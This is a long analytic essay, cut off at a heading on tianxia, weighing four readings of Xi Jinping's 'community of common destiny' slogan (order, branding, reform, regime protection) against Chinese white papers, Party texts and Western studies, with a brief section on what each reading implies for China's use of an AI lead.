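# The "community of common destiny for mankind": rival readings of Xi Jinping's slogan and what it implies for AI

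## The slogan, the four initiatives and four ways to read them

"Community of common destiny for mankind" (in Chinese, *renlei mingyun gongtongti*) is the phrase Xi Jinping's government uses to present its aims for the world. Xi heads both the Chinese state and the Chinese Communist Party (here "the Party"), which directs the state and its foreign policy. The government now prefers the English translation "community with a shared future for humanity", though the Chinese phrase has not changed. Chen, in *Community of Common Destiny for Mankind*, an entry in a dictionary of Party language, attributes the new translation to worry that "destiny" sounded inevitable, even expansionist, to foreigners.

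Taken at its word, the slogan means that countries depend on one another so heavily that none can be safe or prosperous alone. They should therefore trade, develop and settle disputes together, whatever their political systems, and none should dominate the rest. Mwangi (2026) gives roughly this version in *Why President Xi's vision matters for a changing world*, a column carried by the state news agency Xinhua. The Center for Strategic Translation, which translates and annotates Party texts, finds an underlying grievance that Western powers built the present order for themselves and pass off their own values as universal.

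The slogan has high official status. Yang Jiechi, then the Politburo member responsible for foreign policy, said in 2018 that building this community was the overall goal of China's foreign affairs work, and the phrase entered the state constitution that year. People's Daily's *China to work with all countries to build a community* (2026) reported that Vice President Han Zheng used it before the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026.

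### How a Party formulation works

The slogan is what the Party calls a *tifa*, or formulation, a fixed wording that the leadership approves and officials must repeat. Wang (2025), in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, a study for the American research organization RAND, describes how a *tifa* is made. Officials argue over policy in internal channels. A drafting team writes a document, leaders send it back with revisions, and a senior body, typically the Politburo, approves it. Along the way, they settle on a phrase that sums up the decision. One group working on political reform in the 1980s spent two days choosing its phrase. Party newspapers then publish the result, and members down to the smallest Party branch learn it in study sessions.

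After that, officials repeat it word for word. This practice, called *biaotai* ("declaring one's position"), works as a loyalty test. The system has no place for loyal opposition, so an official who leaves the phrase out seems to be resisting the leader who coined it. Wang cites a local official who explained that a report to superiors is not a good report if it omits the projects they have ordered, however much work it describes. Xi himself has complained about cadres who memorize formulations and do nothing more.

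Repetition can show that a slogan has gained support within the Party. In 2014 Xi began pressing the Party to rank national security equally with economic growth, and for years few officials took up the wording. Wang counted 40 uses of the eventual formulation in Chinese newspapers in 2019. The leadership endorsed it in 2020, and the count rose to 655 that year and 1,594 the next. Observers could infer from those counts that Xi had won an argument inside the Party, but they could infer much less about what China would do. Wang acknowledges that such findings are "rarely sufficient to indicate what CCP leaders will do next".

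According to CLAWS, an Indian defence think tank, Chinese leaders tend to launch a phrase while its details are still vague, and officials then compete to fill them in. A ministry that wants money for a port or a scholarship scheme has good reason to describe it in the slogan's terms, whether or not it serves a larger plan. Many officials would therefore invoke the community of common destiny whether Beijing had a blueprint for the world or only used the slogan to label unrelated projects.

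### The four initiatives

Four initiatives are meant to put the slogan into practice. China's Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 names them together as contributions to building the community, in a passage translated in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Decoding China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026).

Xi proposed the Global Development Initiative (GDI) to the UN General Assembly in September 2021. Its stated purpose is to put development and shared prosperity at the centre of international cooperation.

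The Global Security Initiative (GSI) followed in April 2022 at the Boao Forum, an annual conference in southern China. It calls for "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable" security, which in practice means dialogue and respect for sovereignty instead of confrontation between blocs.

Xi launched the Global Civilization Initiative (GCI) in spring 2023 at a meeting with political parties from around the world. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA, 2024) notes that he spoke as head of the Party. Through the initiative, he asks countries to respect one another's civilizations and not to impose their own values or models.

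Xi presented the Global Governance Initiative (GGI) on 1 September 2025 in Tianjin, at an enlarged meeting of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a Eurasian security grouping. According to China Daily's *Xi proposes Global Governance Initiative at largest-ever SCO summit* (2025), it aims for a "more just and equitable" system of global governance, and the first of its five principles is sovereign equality.

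The Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of ports, railways and other infrastructure abroad, is older than all four initiatives. Mwangi describes it as the platform for practical cooperation.

### What would count as a China-centred order

Much of the dispute over the slogan is about whether it describes a China-centred (or Sinocentric) order, a term writers use loosely. Here it means an international order in which other states defer to China on matters it cares about and China sets or vetoes the main rules. A government defers when it gives way in advance on a question it would otherwise decide differently, because opposing Beijing has come to seem too damaging or improper.

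Several weaker positions resemble this, including regional primacy, which means deference to China within Asia. An opinion piece in the South China Morning Post takes the slogan to mean a move away from the arrangement in which most Asia-Pacific countries look to the United States for security and to China for growth. China could bring about that change while other powers continued to write the world's rules for trade and finance.

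A veto over rules is weaker still, because it lets a state block decisions without making other states defer to it. China already has a veto in the UN Security Council, but so does France, and nobody speaks of a France-centred order.

A great power with ordinary influence pays, persuades or threatens other states case by case and often gets its way, but they can refuse and withstand the consequences. A world of spheres of influence has several centres, each with its own neighbourhood, whereas a China-centred order has only one. In *The Shenzhen Summit Supplants Yalta*, Gardels (2026) sees spheres of influence in the November 2026 meeting of Xi, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin.

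Chinese officials regularly promise never to seek "hegemony", which English readers take as a promise not to dominate. But in Chinese usage, the Center for Strategic Translation explains, a hegemon is a state whose predominance depends on coercion. If China sat at the center of world trade and other states deferred to it because they found it profitable, it would not be a hegemon in this sense, though it could still meet both conditions of the definition above.

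### Four readings

On the *order reading*, the slogan and the initiatives outline a China-centred order. Tobin's *Xi's Vision for Transforming Global Governance* (2018) stated this concern early, and the concern persists. In November, Hindustan Times reprinted an article from The Economist under the headline *Xi Jinping's plan for a China-centric world order* (2026).

On the *branding reading*, the slogan and initiatives are mainly labels for existing policy, useful for building prestige abroad and loyalty at home. On the *reform reading*, they are proposals to redistribute influence within the United Nations system without putting any one state on top. On the *regime-protection reading*, their aim is to establish international norms that keep one-party rule safe from outside pressure, whether or not China is dominant. Chen's account lends this last reading some support, since she finds in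 the slogan a view of human rights that puts the state well ahead of the individual.

Some of these readings can be true together. Order and reform exclude each other as final aims, because either one state ends up on top or none does. Regime protection is compatible with any of the others, since a government can want to secure its own rule and also want primacy, prestige, or more votes at the International Monetary Fund. The branding reading is a claim about the slogan and leaves China's ambitions open. If it is right, the order reading misinterprets the slogan, but Beijing might still want to run the world and have kept that plan out of its slogans. Different readings may also fit different initiatives. The GDI could be mostly a label while the GSI actually helps keep the Party secure.

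Each reading leads one to expect different behaviour.

| | Order | Branding | Reform | Regime protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | China at the hub or in the lead; rules that bind others more than China | Elastic wording; old programmes under new names | Concrete proposals on seats, votes and quotas, some of which would limit China | Sovereignty, non-interference, each state's right to define human rights |
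| Money | Large new sums, steered to states whose deference matters most | Existing budgets with a new label | More funds through UN bodies that others help control | Modest sums for training officials, parties, media and police |
| Security commitments | Guarantees or bases that make partners rely on China | Nothing beyond existing practice | Troops and money for UN missions | Help against unrest, no promise against invasion |
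| Refusals | Penalties for staying out, even where Party rule is not at stake | Some courting, then indifference | Bargaining and amended texts | Penalties for criticism of Party rule, tolerance of other refusals |
| AI | Access to Chinese systems in exchange for alignment; standards that China controls | AI added to the slogan's list while firms carry on as before | A body in which China can lose a vote | Norms that let each state control AI within its borders |

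Real policy will be messier than any column.

### Which evidence can tell them apart

A fact helps us choose between readings only where they predict different things. Much of the writing on the slogan ignores this.

The chapter on the slogan stood 60th of 61 in the Party's recommendations for the Five-Year Plan in October 2025 and 24th of 62 in the final plan of March 2026. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's analysis infers a dramatic rise in priority. That may be right, and Wang also thinks that a formulation's place in major documents matters more than how often it appears. But a government would move the slogan up whether it wanted dominance, prestige, reform or safety, so the move is evidence that the slogan matters to the Party but very little evidence of why.

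Official language has the same weakness. SWP (2025), the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, observes that Chinese diplomacy deliberately reinterprets familiar political terms, and that China's commitments to the UN Charter come alongside talk of every state's "legitimate security concerns". Praise for the Charter could therefore come from a sincere reformer or from a government that means to change what the Charter is taken to require. Silence can be a little more informative. Leonard (2026) reports that Chinese thinkers tend not to work out what a China-led order would look like, and expect a long period of disorder instead. This is weak evidence against the view that a detailed blueprint exists.

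Some made-up numbers show how large the differences can be. Suppose a reader thinks exactly one of the four readings names the slogan's main purpose, and starts by giving each a 25% chance. To update on a piece of evidence, the reader multiplies each 25% by the probability of seeing that evidence if that reading were true, then rescales the four results so they add up to 100%.

A pledge never to seek hegemony is weak evidence for choosing between the readings. It is easy to make, and given the Chinese meaning of the word, even a government bent on a China-centred order could make it sincerely. If the chance of hearing the pledge is 95% under the order reading and 97% under each of the others, hearing it lowers the probability of the order reading from 25% to 24.6%. Hearing it again next year should change that probability even less, since everyone would already expect it.

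If China signed a treaty within ten years committing its forces to defend a distant partner, it would take on a commitment that costs money and could mean war. The order reading makes this more likely than the other three do. A label does not need military backing, a UN reformer would work through the UN, and a Party worried about its own survival has little reason to fight for another country's borders. If the chance of such a treaty is 30% under the order reading and 5% under each of the others, signing one would raise the probability of the order reading from 25% to 67%.

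If the treaty never comes, the probability of the order reading drops only to about 20%, because the treaty was unlikely even on that reading. In *After Shenzhen, Europe Should Convene the Middle Powers*, Buti and Bertoldi (2026) argue that neither Beijing nor Washington is willing to bear the burden of the security on which other countries depend. If they are right about Beijing, that is mild evidence against the order reading.

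The 30% is also open to argument. The Center for Strategic Translation sets out a version of the order reading in which security treaties crumble and bilateral trade holds the new order together, with China as the hub. Such an order would hardly need guarantees. Someone with this version in mind might put the chance of the treaty at 10%, and a treaty would then raise the probability of the order reading only to 40%. It therefore helps to say beforehand what one expects to see. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's analysis does this for one of its own claims. It predicts that a worried China will concentrate on its neighbourhood, and gives heavier spending on the four initiatives outside the Pacific as the sign that the prediction was wrong.

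### Why this bears on AI

Chinese officials have already brought artificial intelligence into this diplomacy. FIIA notes that the GSI's concept paper calls for new international platforms to address the security risks of emerging technologies, including AI, and offers to train people from developing countries. According to ChinaFile's *China's Vision for World Order* (2023), Xi used his speech at the Belt and Road forum in October 2023 to present China as an alternative source of AI standards for the developing world.

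The larger reason concerns what would happen if China pulled ahead in AI. An AI lead is a period in which one country's best systems are clearly more capable than anyone else's, whether by a few months or decisively. It would let a government do more, but how the government used it would depend on what it wanted. If Beijing wants deference, it could ration access to its best systems and ask for loyalty in return. If it mainly wants to keep the Party safe, it might use the same systems to watch its critics at home and abroad, and care little who else had them. A state's plans for the world, as far as outsiders can tell what they are, are among the few early clues to how it would use a lead.

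## What the official texts say

### From Taiwan to the constitution

The phrase is older than Xi's leadership, and an early official use concerned Taiwan. Qian (2019), in *The Birth of a Foreign Policy Catchphrase*, quotes Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, telling the 2007 Party congress that mainlanders and Taiwanese were "a community of destiny connected by blood". Chen finds the Taiwan usage in Hu's report to the next congress, in November 2012, but Qian's quotation shows that it dates from at least 2007. The 2012 report added *renlei*, "mankind". In a passage on foreign policy, Hu asked countries to accommodate one another's legitimate concerns while pursuing their own interests, and described this as awareness of a community of common destiny.

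Chinese newspapers had used the shorter "community of destiny" for decades, at first with contempt. Qian traces it to the early 1950s, when Chinese translators published Stalin's attack on Otto Bauer, an Austrian socialist who had defined nations as communities of destiny. People's Daily first printed the phrase in 1965, in a report on North Korean anger at a treaty between Japan and South Korea. By 1977 the paper was quoting Japan's prime minister, with approval, on the community of destiny between Japan and China. In the 1980s it applied the phrase to Japanese companies and farmers who profited from each other. Between 2007 and 2012 the phrase appeared in 140 of its articles, on subjects including Taiwan, China's ethnic groups and the Sichuan earthquake. Because the Party had already used the phrase for so many subjects, the phrase alone is weak evidence of a plan for the world.

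Xi gradually turned the phrase from a description into the set of goals it now stands for. In Moscow in March 2013, he said that people in one global village had increasingly become a community of common destiny. That October, he told a conference on relations with China's neighbours that awareness of this community should "take root in the neighboring countries", which made spreading that awareness a task for officials. In 2015 he gave the UN General Assembly a list of five things for states to do, and in 2017 he gave a UN audience in Geneva five goals for the world.

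| | Five points, New York, 2015 | Five goals, Geneva, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | Partnerships between equals, with extensive consultation | Lasting peace through dialogue |
| Security | Fair security that countries build together | Common security through joint efforts |
| Economy | Open, innovative development that benefits everyone | Common prosperity through "win-win" cooperation |
| Culture | More exchange between civilizations | An open, inclusive world through mutual learning |
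| Environment | Nature and green development first | A clean, beautiful world through low-carbon development |

The rows on security, the economy and culture foreshadow the Global Security Initiative, Global Development Initiative and Global Civilization Initiative. Few governments would object to anything in either list, and neither list sets a specific duty or deadline for any state.

The Party wrote the phrase into its own constitution in October 2017. The phrase entered the state constitution the next year, and Chen notes that the drafters placed it ahead of China's older pledges to oppose imperialism, hegemonism and colonialism.

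### "Destiny", "future" and the European echo

Official translators have rendered the same Chinese words in several ways. The phrase was "common destiny" in Xi's Moscow speech, "shared destiny" in his speech to Indonesia's parliament seven months later, and "shared future" by his UN speech of September 2015. Qian regards "destiny" as much closer to the Chinese *mingyun*, which can also mean fate and in everyday speech suggests submission to a higher will. The English slogan now sounds more voluntary than the Chinese one. Chen mentions the worry that "destiny" implies inevitability, as well as an unfortunate echo of "co-prosperity", the word imperial Japan used for its wartime empire in Asia.

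European treaties have also used similar language. Bandurski (2019), in *The Future of Common Destiny*, points to the 1951 Treaty of Paris, with which six countries began the process that led to the European Union. Its preamble refers to institutions that would give direction to "their future common destiny". The European constitutional treaty of 2004, which some members never ratified, again referred to forging a common destiny, this time "with due regard for the rights of each individual".

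Bandurski thinks there is a strong case that the Party drew on this language. His evidence is mostly that the wording is similar, and Qian suggests a more direct source. In January 2009 Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, wrote in the New York Times of a "design for a common destiny" across the Pacific, and People's Daily translated this as a "community of common destiny". Nobody has produced a drafter's account that would settle where the phrase came from.

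The difference between the two versions is better established than the borrowing. In 1951, the six governments took "common destiny" as a reason to give up some sovereignty, and gave a joint authority and a court power to bind them in coal and steel. Xi told the UN in 2015 that sovereignty protects every country's right to choose its own social system and path of development, free from interference. Bandurski sums up this version as "Nations should do business, and mind their own business." He also finds it well before Xi, in 1999, when China's foreign minister Tang Jiaxuan told the General Assembly after NATO's war over Kosovo that human rights were in essence each country's internal affair.

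### The 2023 white paper

The fullest official account of the slogan is *A Global Community of Shared Future* (2023), a policy white paper from the State Council Information Office, the publicity office of China's cabinet. It calls on states to form partnerships instead of alliances, and on large countries to treat small ones as equals. It also calls on states to keep their markets open, to stop "decoupling" their economies from China's, and to respect each other's "core interests and major concerns" and the social systems other peoples have chosen.

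The request to respect core interests is the most demanding, because each government writes its own list. China's list includes Taiwan, so a country that sold weapons to Taipei would fail to meet the request, whatever its own view of Taiwan's status. On paper, China would owe other countries the same restraint. The texts contain no method for resolving conflicts between two countries' core interests, such as when both claim the same islands.

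The government rejects a longer list of things, including bloc politics, the law of the jungle, unilateral sanctions and "the 'universal values' defined by a handful of Western countries". The white paper instead promotes "common values of humanity", which are peace, development, equity, justice, democracy and freedom. Democracy and freedom are also common in Western speeches, but the white paper lets each country interpret them for itself. It says that "Democracy is not Coca-Cola", meaning that countries need not all adopt a single version made in one country.

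The official texts also deny that a rising power must seek hegemony, and promise that China never will. As evidence, they claim that China was long among the strongest countries and has no record of colonization or aggression. The white paper does not discuss China's 1979 invasion of Vietnam.

### The Global Governance Initiative on paper

Two years later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs took a milder tone in its *Concept Paper on the Global Governance Initiative* (2025). The ministry finds three faults in international institutions: the Global South has too little representation, states ignore the UN Charter and Security Council resolutions, and the institutions achieve too little. It proposes five principles: sovereign equality, the international rule of law, multilateralism, a "people-centered approach" and real results.

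The concept paper calls on major countries to lead in obeying international law, developed countries to provide more resources, and developing countries to "pull together for strength". In areas without settled rules, such as cyberspace and outer space, it calls for governments to write them by "extensive consensus". It rejects unilateral sanctions, double standards, outside interference in domestic affairs and "discriminatory and exclusionary arrangements". The words "hegemony", "alliance" and "universal values" do not appear, and a government on good terms with Washington could endorse the text without insulting anyone.

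The sharper language returned on 17 June 2026 in *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026), a 45-page white paper from China's State Council Information Office. It appeared just as the G7 group of rich democracies published its own prescriptions, according to Chatham House's *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026). The office complains of countries that bully the weak, carve out spheres of influence and build "small yards with high walls" around their technology. It blames "a certain major power" for leaving international organizations, cutting off their funds and paralysing the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement system. It also rejects several Western theories by name, including hegemonic stability theory, which holds that the world economy works best when one dominant state underwrites it, and democratic peace theory, which holds that democracies do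 not fight each other.

This white paper comes closer to proposing specific reforms than the other two texts do. Beijing wants the International Monetary Fund to realign its quotas, which determine members' votes, and the World Bank to review its shareholdings, both on agreed timetables. It wants more developing countries on the UN Security Council, with priority for Africa. It also says it will seek no new "special and differential treatment" (easier terms for developing countries) at the World Trade Organization. This is a modest concession of the kind one would expect if the reform reading is right.

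The Security Council passage is less impressive. The government gives no number of seats and does not mention the veto, though it complains that the unnamed major power has blocked Council resolutions. Permanent members block resolutions with the veto, which China also has.

### Changing an order without replacing it

All three documents contain a denial that China wants to replace the existing order, and all three contain passages that call for changing it.

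| | On keeping the order | On changing it |
|---|---|---|
| White paper, 2023 | No wish to see the system "dismantled or started afresh" | The order is "increasingly out of step with the changing times", and China "leads the reform" of global governance |
| Concept paper, 2025 | No wish to "overturn the existing international order" or create a framework outside it | Redress "historical injustice" and give developing countries more say |
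| White paper, 2026 | No need to rebuild the system "in full" or replace it "entirely" | Break free from the "core-periphery" framework of "the old international order" |

These passages are consistent if one accepts Beijing's account of the existing order. In the 2023 white paper, China's State Council Information Office recognizes one system, with the UN at its core, and one set of rules, based on the UN Charter. It describes the "so-called rules-based order", the term American and European officials prefer, as a pretext for stirring up a new Cold War. On this account, the order never included American alliances, American sanctions or the expectation that countries become liberal democracies, so China can oppose all of them and still call itself the order's defender.

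An American diplomat would draw the boundary elsewhere, and would have a point, at least on human rights. The UN's own members negotiated its human rights treaties, which limit what a government may do to its citizens. If China tried to weaken those treaties, it would be trying to change the UN order itself.

In a March 2025 study, Chatham House goes further, arguing that the 2023 white paper can only be interpreted as expressing a desire to establish an alternative to a US-led order and to justify China's efforts to gain influence. The desire for an alternative is hard to dispute, given how much of the white paper criticizes American conduct. But the white paper is compatible with both an order that China leads and one that nobody leads. The same study describes the vision as "Westphalian", meaning that it treats states as sovereign equals with no authority above them. The qualifiers "in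 full" and "entirely" in the 2026 text also leave room for replacing parts of the system, but the text doesn't indicate which parts.

### Disputes, refusals and individuals

The documents repeatedly recommend "extensive consultation and joint contribution for shared benefit" but give no procedure for it. They state that global affairs "should be decided by all" without specifying whether that requires unanimity or a majority. For disputes between states, the 2023 white paper recommends negotiation between the parties. The 2026 white paper also supports the UN's judicial bodies and praises a new mediation organization in Hong Kong, where mediators can propose a settlement but not impose one.

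Both white papers say that states must apply international law equally and not selectively. In 2016 a tribunal under the UN's law of the sea convention ruled largely in favour of the Philippines and against China's claims in the South China Sea. Beijing rejected the ruling, and neither paper mentions it.

The texts are equally vague about governments that decline to join in. They threaten no penalties, but they also never say that a country may keep its American alliance, stay out of the four initiatives and remain in good standing. Instead, they present a philosophy of history in which refusal is bound to fail. The 2023 text says of the integrated world that "those who turn their back on it will have no place in it", and that a country which ignores the trend of global development "will be abandoned by history". The 2026 text says that "no one should look on, hesitate, or slack off". This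 may be only the way Party drafters write, but a Japanese or Philippine official still couldn't tell from these texts what would happen if their government refused.

Individuals appear mostly as people whom governments serve. Under the "people-centered approach" of 2025 and 2026, governments are to provide them with greater "fulfillment" and "safety". The 2026 white paper, unlike the concept paper, uses the term "human rights", and proposes to protect these rights through security, advance them through development and promote them through cooperation. It counts 29 human rights instruments that China has joined and six Chinese terms on the UN Human Rights Council. It does not describe how a person could act, in a court or before an international body, against a government that violates these rights.

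This omission fits the regime-protection reading best, because a country that only wanted more votes for the Global South could have asked for them without taking a position on what citizens may claim from their rulers. But Tang took much the same position in 1999, so the omission cannot show that the slogan introduced a new policy.

### What Party members read

The white papers are written for foreigners, and the 2023 paper's stated hope is to improve understanding "in the international community". Fewer of the Party's texts for its own members have been translated, but those that have are more explicit about China's leadership.

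Bandurski quotes a November 2018 article in Red Flag, a Party journal, in which China carries the slogan as its banner and is "leading the current of the times". In the English white paper of 2023, the slogan itself is "a great banner that leads the trend of the times". Foreign readers can still see that Beijing wants a leading role, because the same white paper describes China as leading the reform of global governance, and the 2026 white paper refers to China's "leadership of global governance in the new era".

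The domestic version is blunter on human rights. Bandurski cites an April 2019 article in *Seeking Truth* (*Qiushi*), the journal of the Party's Central Committee. The article makes peace and security the precondition for human rights, development their core content, and sovereignty and equality among nations their foundation. The 2026 white paper keeps security and development but replaces sovereignty with "cooperation".

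At the 2013 conference on neighbouring countries, Xi described a publicity campaign, a practical side of the slogan that the white papers lack. He asked for awareness of the community to take root abroad, and in the same passage told officials to "tell China's story" and to connect the "Chinese dream", his phrase for national revival, with the hopes of people in neighbouring countries. None of these Party texts contains a secret programme at odds with the public one, but they are only a handful that translators and critics chose to quote.

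### Counting words

Because the official texts are numerous and predictable, some researchers count keywords in them. A March 2025 Chatham House study tracked selected keywords in People's Daily that express a perception of American hostility, and found that their use had risen significantly since 2018, the year Washington began imposing broad tariffs on Chinese goods. The study also notes that Xinhua published a long report called "US Hegemony and Its Perils" in February 2023, the day before China released its concept paper on the GSI. The Party evidently tells its readers more often than before that the United States is a threat, but it could be doing so either because it plans to displace the United States or because it feels threatened.

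*What Does China Want?* (Kang, Wong and Chan, 2025), the most ambitious count, concludes that China is a status quo power, more concerned with the stability of its regime than with the outside world. It describes China's aims as "unambiguous, enduring, and limited" and says they concern its borders, its sovereignty (over Taiwan and Xinjiang, among other places) and its foreign trade. The study drew on 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches, and its main sources were People's Daily, *Qiushi* and speeches by Xi and other senior officials. It used computer-assisted text analysis to track the expressions "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West" and "no intention to replace the United States". According to a review on the Sinica Podcast page, the study found that "struggle", which sounds warlike in English, overwhelmingly refers to domestic problems such as corruption and poverty.

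The slogan is not among the three expressions, so the study bears on it only indirectly. Kang and colleagues do say that Chinese discourse rarely mentions ambitions for global leadership. CGTN (2025), the Chinese state broadcaster, repeated the point approvingly, reporting that terms like "hegemon" and "global leader" were largely absent from authoritative sources. But a search for "global leader" would miss the white papers' claims that China leads the reform of global governance, leads on climate and has "led the Global South in building strength". Leading a reform is a smaller ambition than leading the world, but it is still an ambition for leadership, and the government states it openly.

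International Security, which published the study, printed four critical letters and the authors' reply the next year. In one letter, collected in Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026), *Correspondence*, Ghiselli and Hall argue that "focusing on frequency can miss crucial pieces of evidence". Beijing usually attacks the United States through euphemisms, which a search for the country's name will not find. The white paper of June 2026 supports their point. Its harshest passages concern "a certain major power" and "some countries", without naming the United States.

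The choice of People's Daily causes another problem. The University of Kansas' *Official newspaper of China has reduced foreign news coverage* reports on research by Zhang and colleagues, who examined more than 1 million of the newspaper's articles from 1993 to 2022. They had expected foreign coverage to grow as China became a world power, but found that it shrank. This decline will make the leadership look inward to anyone who studies it through the newspaper. Xi's speeches don't have this problem, so they may be the better of the two sources.

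Chan, one of the study's three authors, has since argued in Perry World House's *The Defensive Aggressor* (June 2026) that China portrays itself as a predictable, status quo power partly to divide the United States from its allies. This is compatible with the study, because a true description can also be useful, but it means that Beijing would have a motive to describe itself this way whether or not the description was true.

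### What texts can and cannot show

The most basic objection to this counting, made by Gruffydd-Jones (2026) in *Correspondence*, is that the data show "what China says it wants". Kang and colleagues had already granted that the stated goals might be empty rhetoric, but they pointed out that Chinese schools teach these goals to children, so they are at least what the Party wants its own people to believe. Gruffydd-Jones replies that this is still different from what the leadership believes.

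Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?*, a newsletter essay defending the study, argues that official statements constrain China's leaders even if none of them believe what they say. By its reasoning, a government that has spent years teaching 1.4 billion people that their country is peaceful and does not seek hegemony will suffer politically if it visibly does the opposite. The essay also accuses sceptics of selection bias for treating Beijing's threats as sincere and its assurances as lies.

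The charge of bias is fair. The argument about constraint is weaker than it looks, because the Party controls the press and can change what its words mean. In 1970 People's Daily was still denouncing the "community of destiny" between Japan and South Korea. Seven years later it welcomed one between Japan and China, and Qian records no sign that the reversal had consequences for anyone. Assurances that schools and newsreaders have repeated for decades may be harder to reverse than one phrase in a newspaper, but it is unclear how much harder.

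In the comments, a newsletter reader made the better point that official discourse would probably look much the same whether or not China had hegemonic ambitions. Rising powers have seldom announced that they meant to dominate. Imperial Japan, for example, presented its expansion as resistance to Western imperialism.

The texts are more useful for answering narrower questions than whether they are sincere. They show what officials must defend in public, which words the government thinks will offend foreigners, and which subjects it prefers to avoid. They also contain commitments specific enough to check. The white papers reject alliances, and according to Chatham House, China has not signed a mutual defence pact since the one with North Korea in 1961. The 2026 white paper restates the first of China's four principles on Ukraine, that the sovereignty and territorial integrity of all countries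 should be upheld. But Chatham House finds that China has given significant diplomatic and economic support to Russia's invasion and to Russian defence industries. The texts therefore describe China's conduct on alliances well, but a reader could not have predicted from them how China would respond when a close partner invaded another country.

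## The argument that the slogan describes a China-centred order

Beijing has never announced that it wants a China-centred order, and the more careful of the writers who think it does admit this. They infer the order from what would change if other countries took the slogan seriously. Their argument, pieced together from several authors, has five steps:

1. A formulation binds officials, so its content matters however bland it sounds.
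2. This formulation stands at the top of China's foreign-policy doctrine.
3. Its content, if China achieved it, would remove the American alliances and liberal norms that limit China.
4. China would gain more from their removal than any other state.
5. So the slogan describes an order centred on China.

Most of the dispute is about whether the evidence supports reading the slogan as a description of a China-centred order. A government can benefit from a change it did not plan, and it can want American power to stop constraining it without wanting to take America's place.

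### How far each author goes

Rolland (2018), of the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American institute, made this argument early in *Beijing's Vision for a Reshaped International Order*. She granted that the slogan had "no official definition" and looked for one in the writings of Chinese officials and scholars. Her most striking find was a paper by Xu Jin and Guo Chu of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body. They describe the slogan as a way to overcome resistance to China's rise. On their account, countries join the community for economic gain, then discover that they need political and security ties with China to protect those gains, and in time "become accustomed" to Chinese leadership. They say that members should take China's side or at least stay neutral, and that the community needs an adversary to hold it together. Rolland has no doubt that they mean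 the United States. The paper would largely settle the debate over the slogan's meaning if Xu and Guo were speaking for the government.

Tobin, then an analyst of Chinese strategy for the US military's Indo-Pacific Command, worked mainly from Xi's speeches. She concluded that if Beijing succeeded, a network of partnerships centred on China would replace the American alliance system, and other countries would come to regard China's authoritarian model as better than electoral democracy. She did not expect Beijing to try to overturn the alliances suddenly, because its leaders dislike chaos they can't control.

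In *China's Vision for a New World Order*, Rolland (2020) drew on a much larger body of Chinese writing and reached a more qualified conclusion. She thinks Chinese elites want "a partial, loose, and malleable hegemony". It would be partial because China would seek a sphere of influence rather than to "rule the world", loose because China would not directly control foreign territory or governments, and malleable because membership would not depend on geography or ideology. A distant democracy could belong as long as it respected the primacy of Beijing's authority and interests.

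Rolland has been frank that much of this is inference. In March 2020 she told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that outsiders could sketch the new order only in broad outline and with "some degree of informed speculation". She sounded more confident in an October brief, which said that key features of the order were already visible in Chinese diplomacy, and she titled an edited follow-up volume *An Emerging China-Centric Order*.

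*Envisioning a Sinocentric World* (Ford 2022) takes this argument further than any other source here. Writing for MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, Ford describes a hierarchy that begins in Asia and then becomes global, with Beijing as "a sort of paterfamilias for the nations of the world". He supports this with long quotations from a RAND study, which describes a more limited role for China outside the Asia-Pacific. In the future that the study attributes to Party strategists, China would be the paramount power in the Asia-Pacific, with client states in Central and Southeast Asia. Washington would defer to it over Taiwan and the nearby seas, and American alliances might "persist in name". Elsewhere China would mostly coordinate and facilitate the work of other regional leaders, although its preferences would prevail over American ones in cyberspace, outer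 space and international law.

In their book *The Political Thought of Xi Jinping* (2024), Steve Tsang and Olivia Cheung of SOAS University of London treat the slogan as part of Xi's wider ideology. The Diplomat's *The Political Aims of Xi Jinping Thought* (2023), an interview about the book, equates Xi's "national rejuvenation" with a "re-creation" of *tianxia*, "all under heaven", the classical Chinese idea of a single moral and political order. Reviewers describe what this involves differently. The Strategist's *From the bookshelf* summarizes it as China surrounded by vassal states. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *A world captured by China*, Tsang and Cheung think that China sees it as making the international order more "democratic", not as seizing leadership from the United States.

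Tsang and Cheung answer their critics in Lampton, Brown and colleagues (2024), *Steve Tsang and Olivia Cheung's The Political Thought of Xi Jinping*. They write that Xi wants to transform the existing liberal order from within, so that it becomes *tianxia* by 2049–50, rather than replace the United States as its hegemon. Other countries can frustrate this ambition, they argue, but cannot change it. Lampton, one of the reviewers, reports their view that Beijing's talk of equality among nations is an "interim" tactical feint. Tsang and Cheung also say that Xi's hold on power matters more to him than any of this.

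The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which heard Rolland's testimony, makes the argument in the boldest terms. In its 2023 report to Congress, excerpted in its *China's Three Global Initiatives*, the commission says that the GDI, GSI and GCI "establish a blueprint for constructing a new global governance system" to replace the American-led one. China would lead that system, and other states would respect and perhaps copy its form of government. The commission cites only one source for this description of the system, a paper from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. It then concedes that the details of China's agenda "remain amorphous", which is hard to reconcile with calling the initiatives a blueprint.

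The commission has not softened its view, and its *U.S.-China Security and Foreign Affairs Year in Review* (2025) reports that Beijing is still building "an alternative world order with itself at the center". Its most powerful symbol of this is a set of pictures from a military parade in Beijing, where the leaders of Russia, North Korea, Iran and about 20 other countries gathered behind Xi. The pictures are weak evidence, however, because the host of a parade usually stands in front. Tobin took her views into government, where she became China director at the National Security Council and contributed to the China strategies of both Trump and Biden, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Liza Tobin Bio* (2025).

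These authors do not all make the same claim. A China-centred order, as defined earlier, requires both that other states defer to China and that China sets or vetoes the main rules. Ford, Tsang and Cheung, and the commission describe something that would qualify. Rolland, who has done the most research in Chinese sources, claims less than the others. The partial hegemony she describes does not quite qualify, because it leaves the United States and the rich democracies outside, with institutions of their own. She warns that a "dual-centered system" could result, which would be a world of spheres of influence in which China's was very large and scattered over several continents.

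### *Tianxia* and the tribute system

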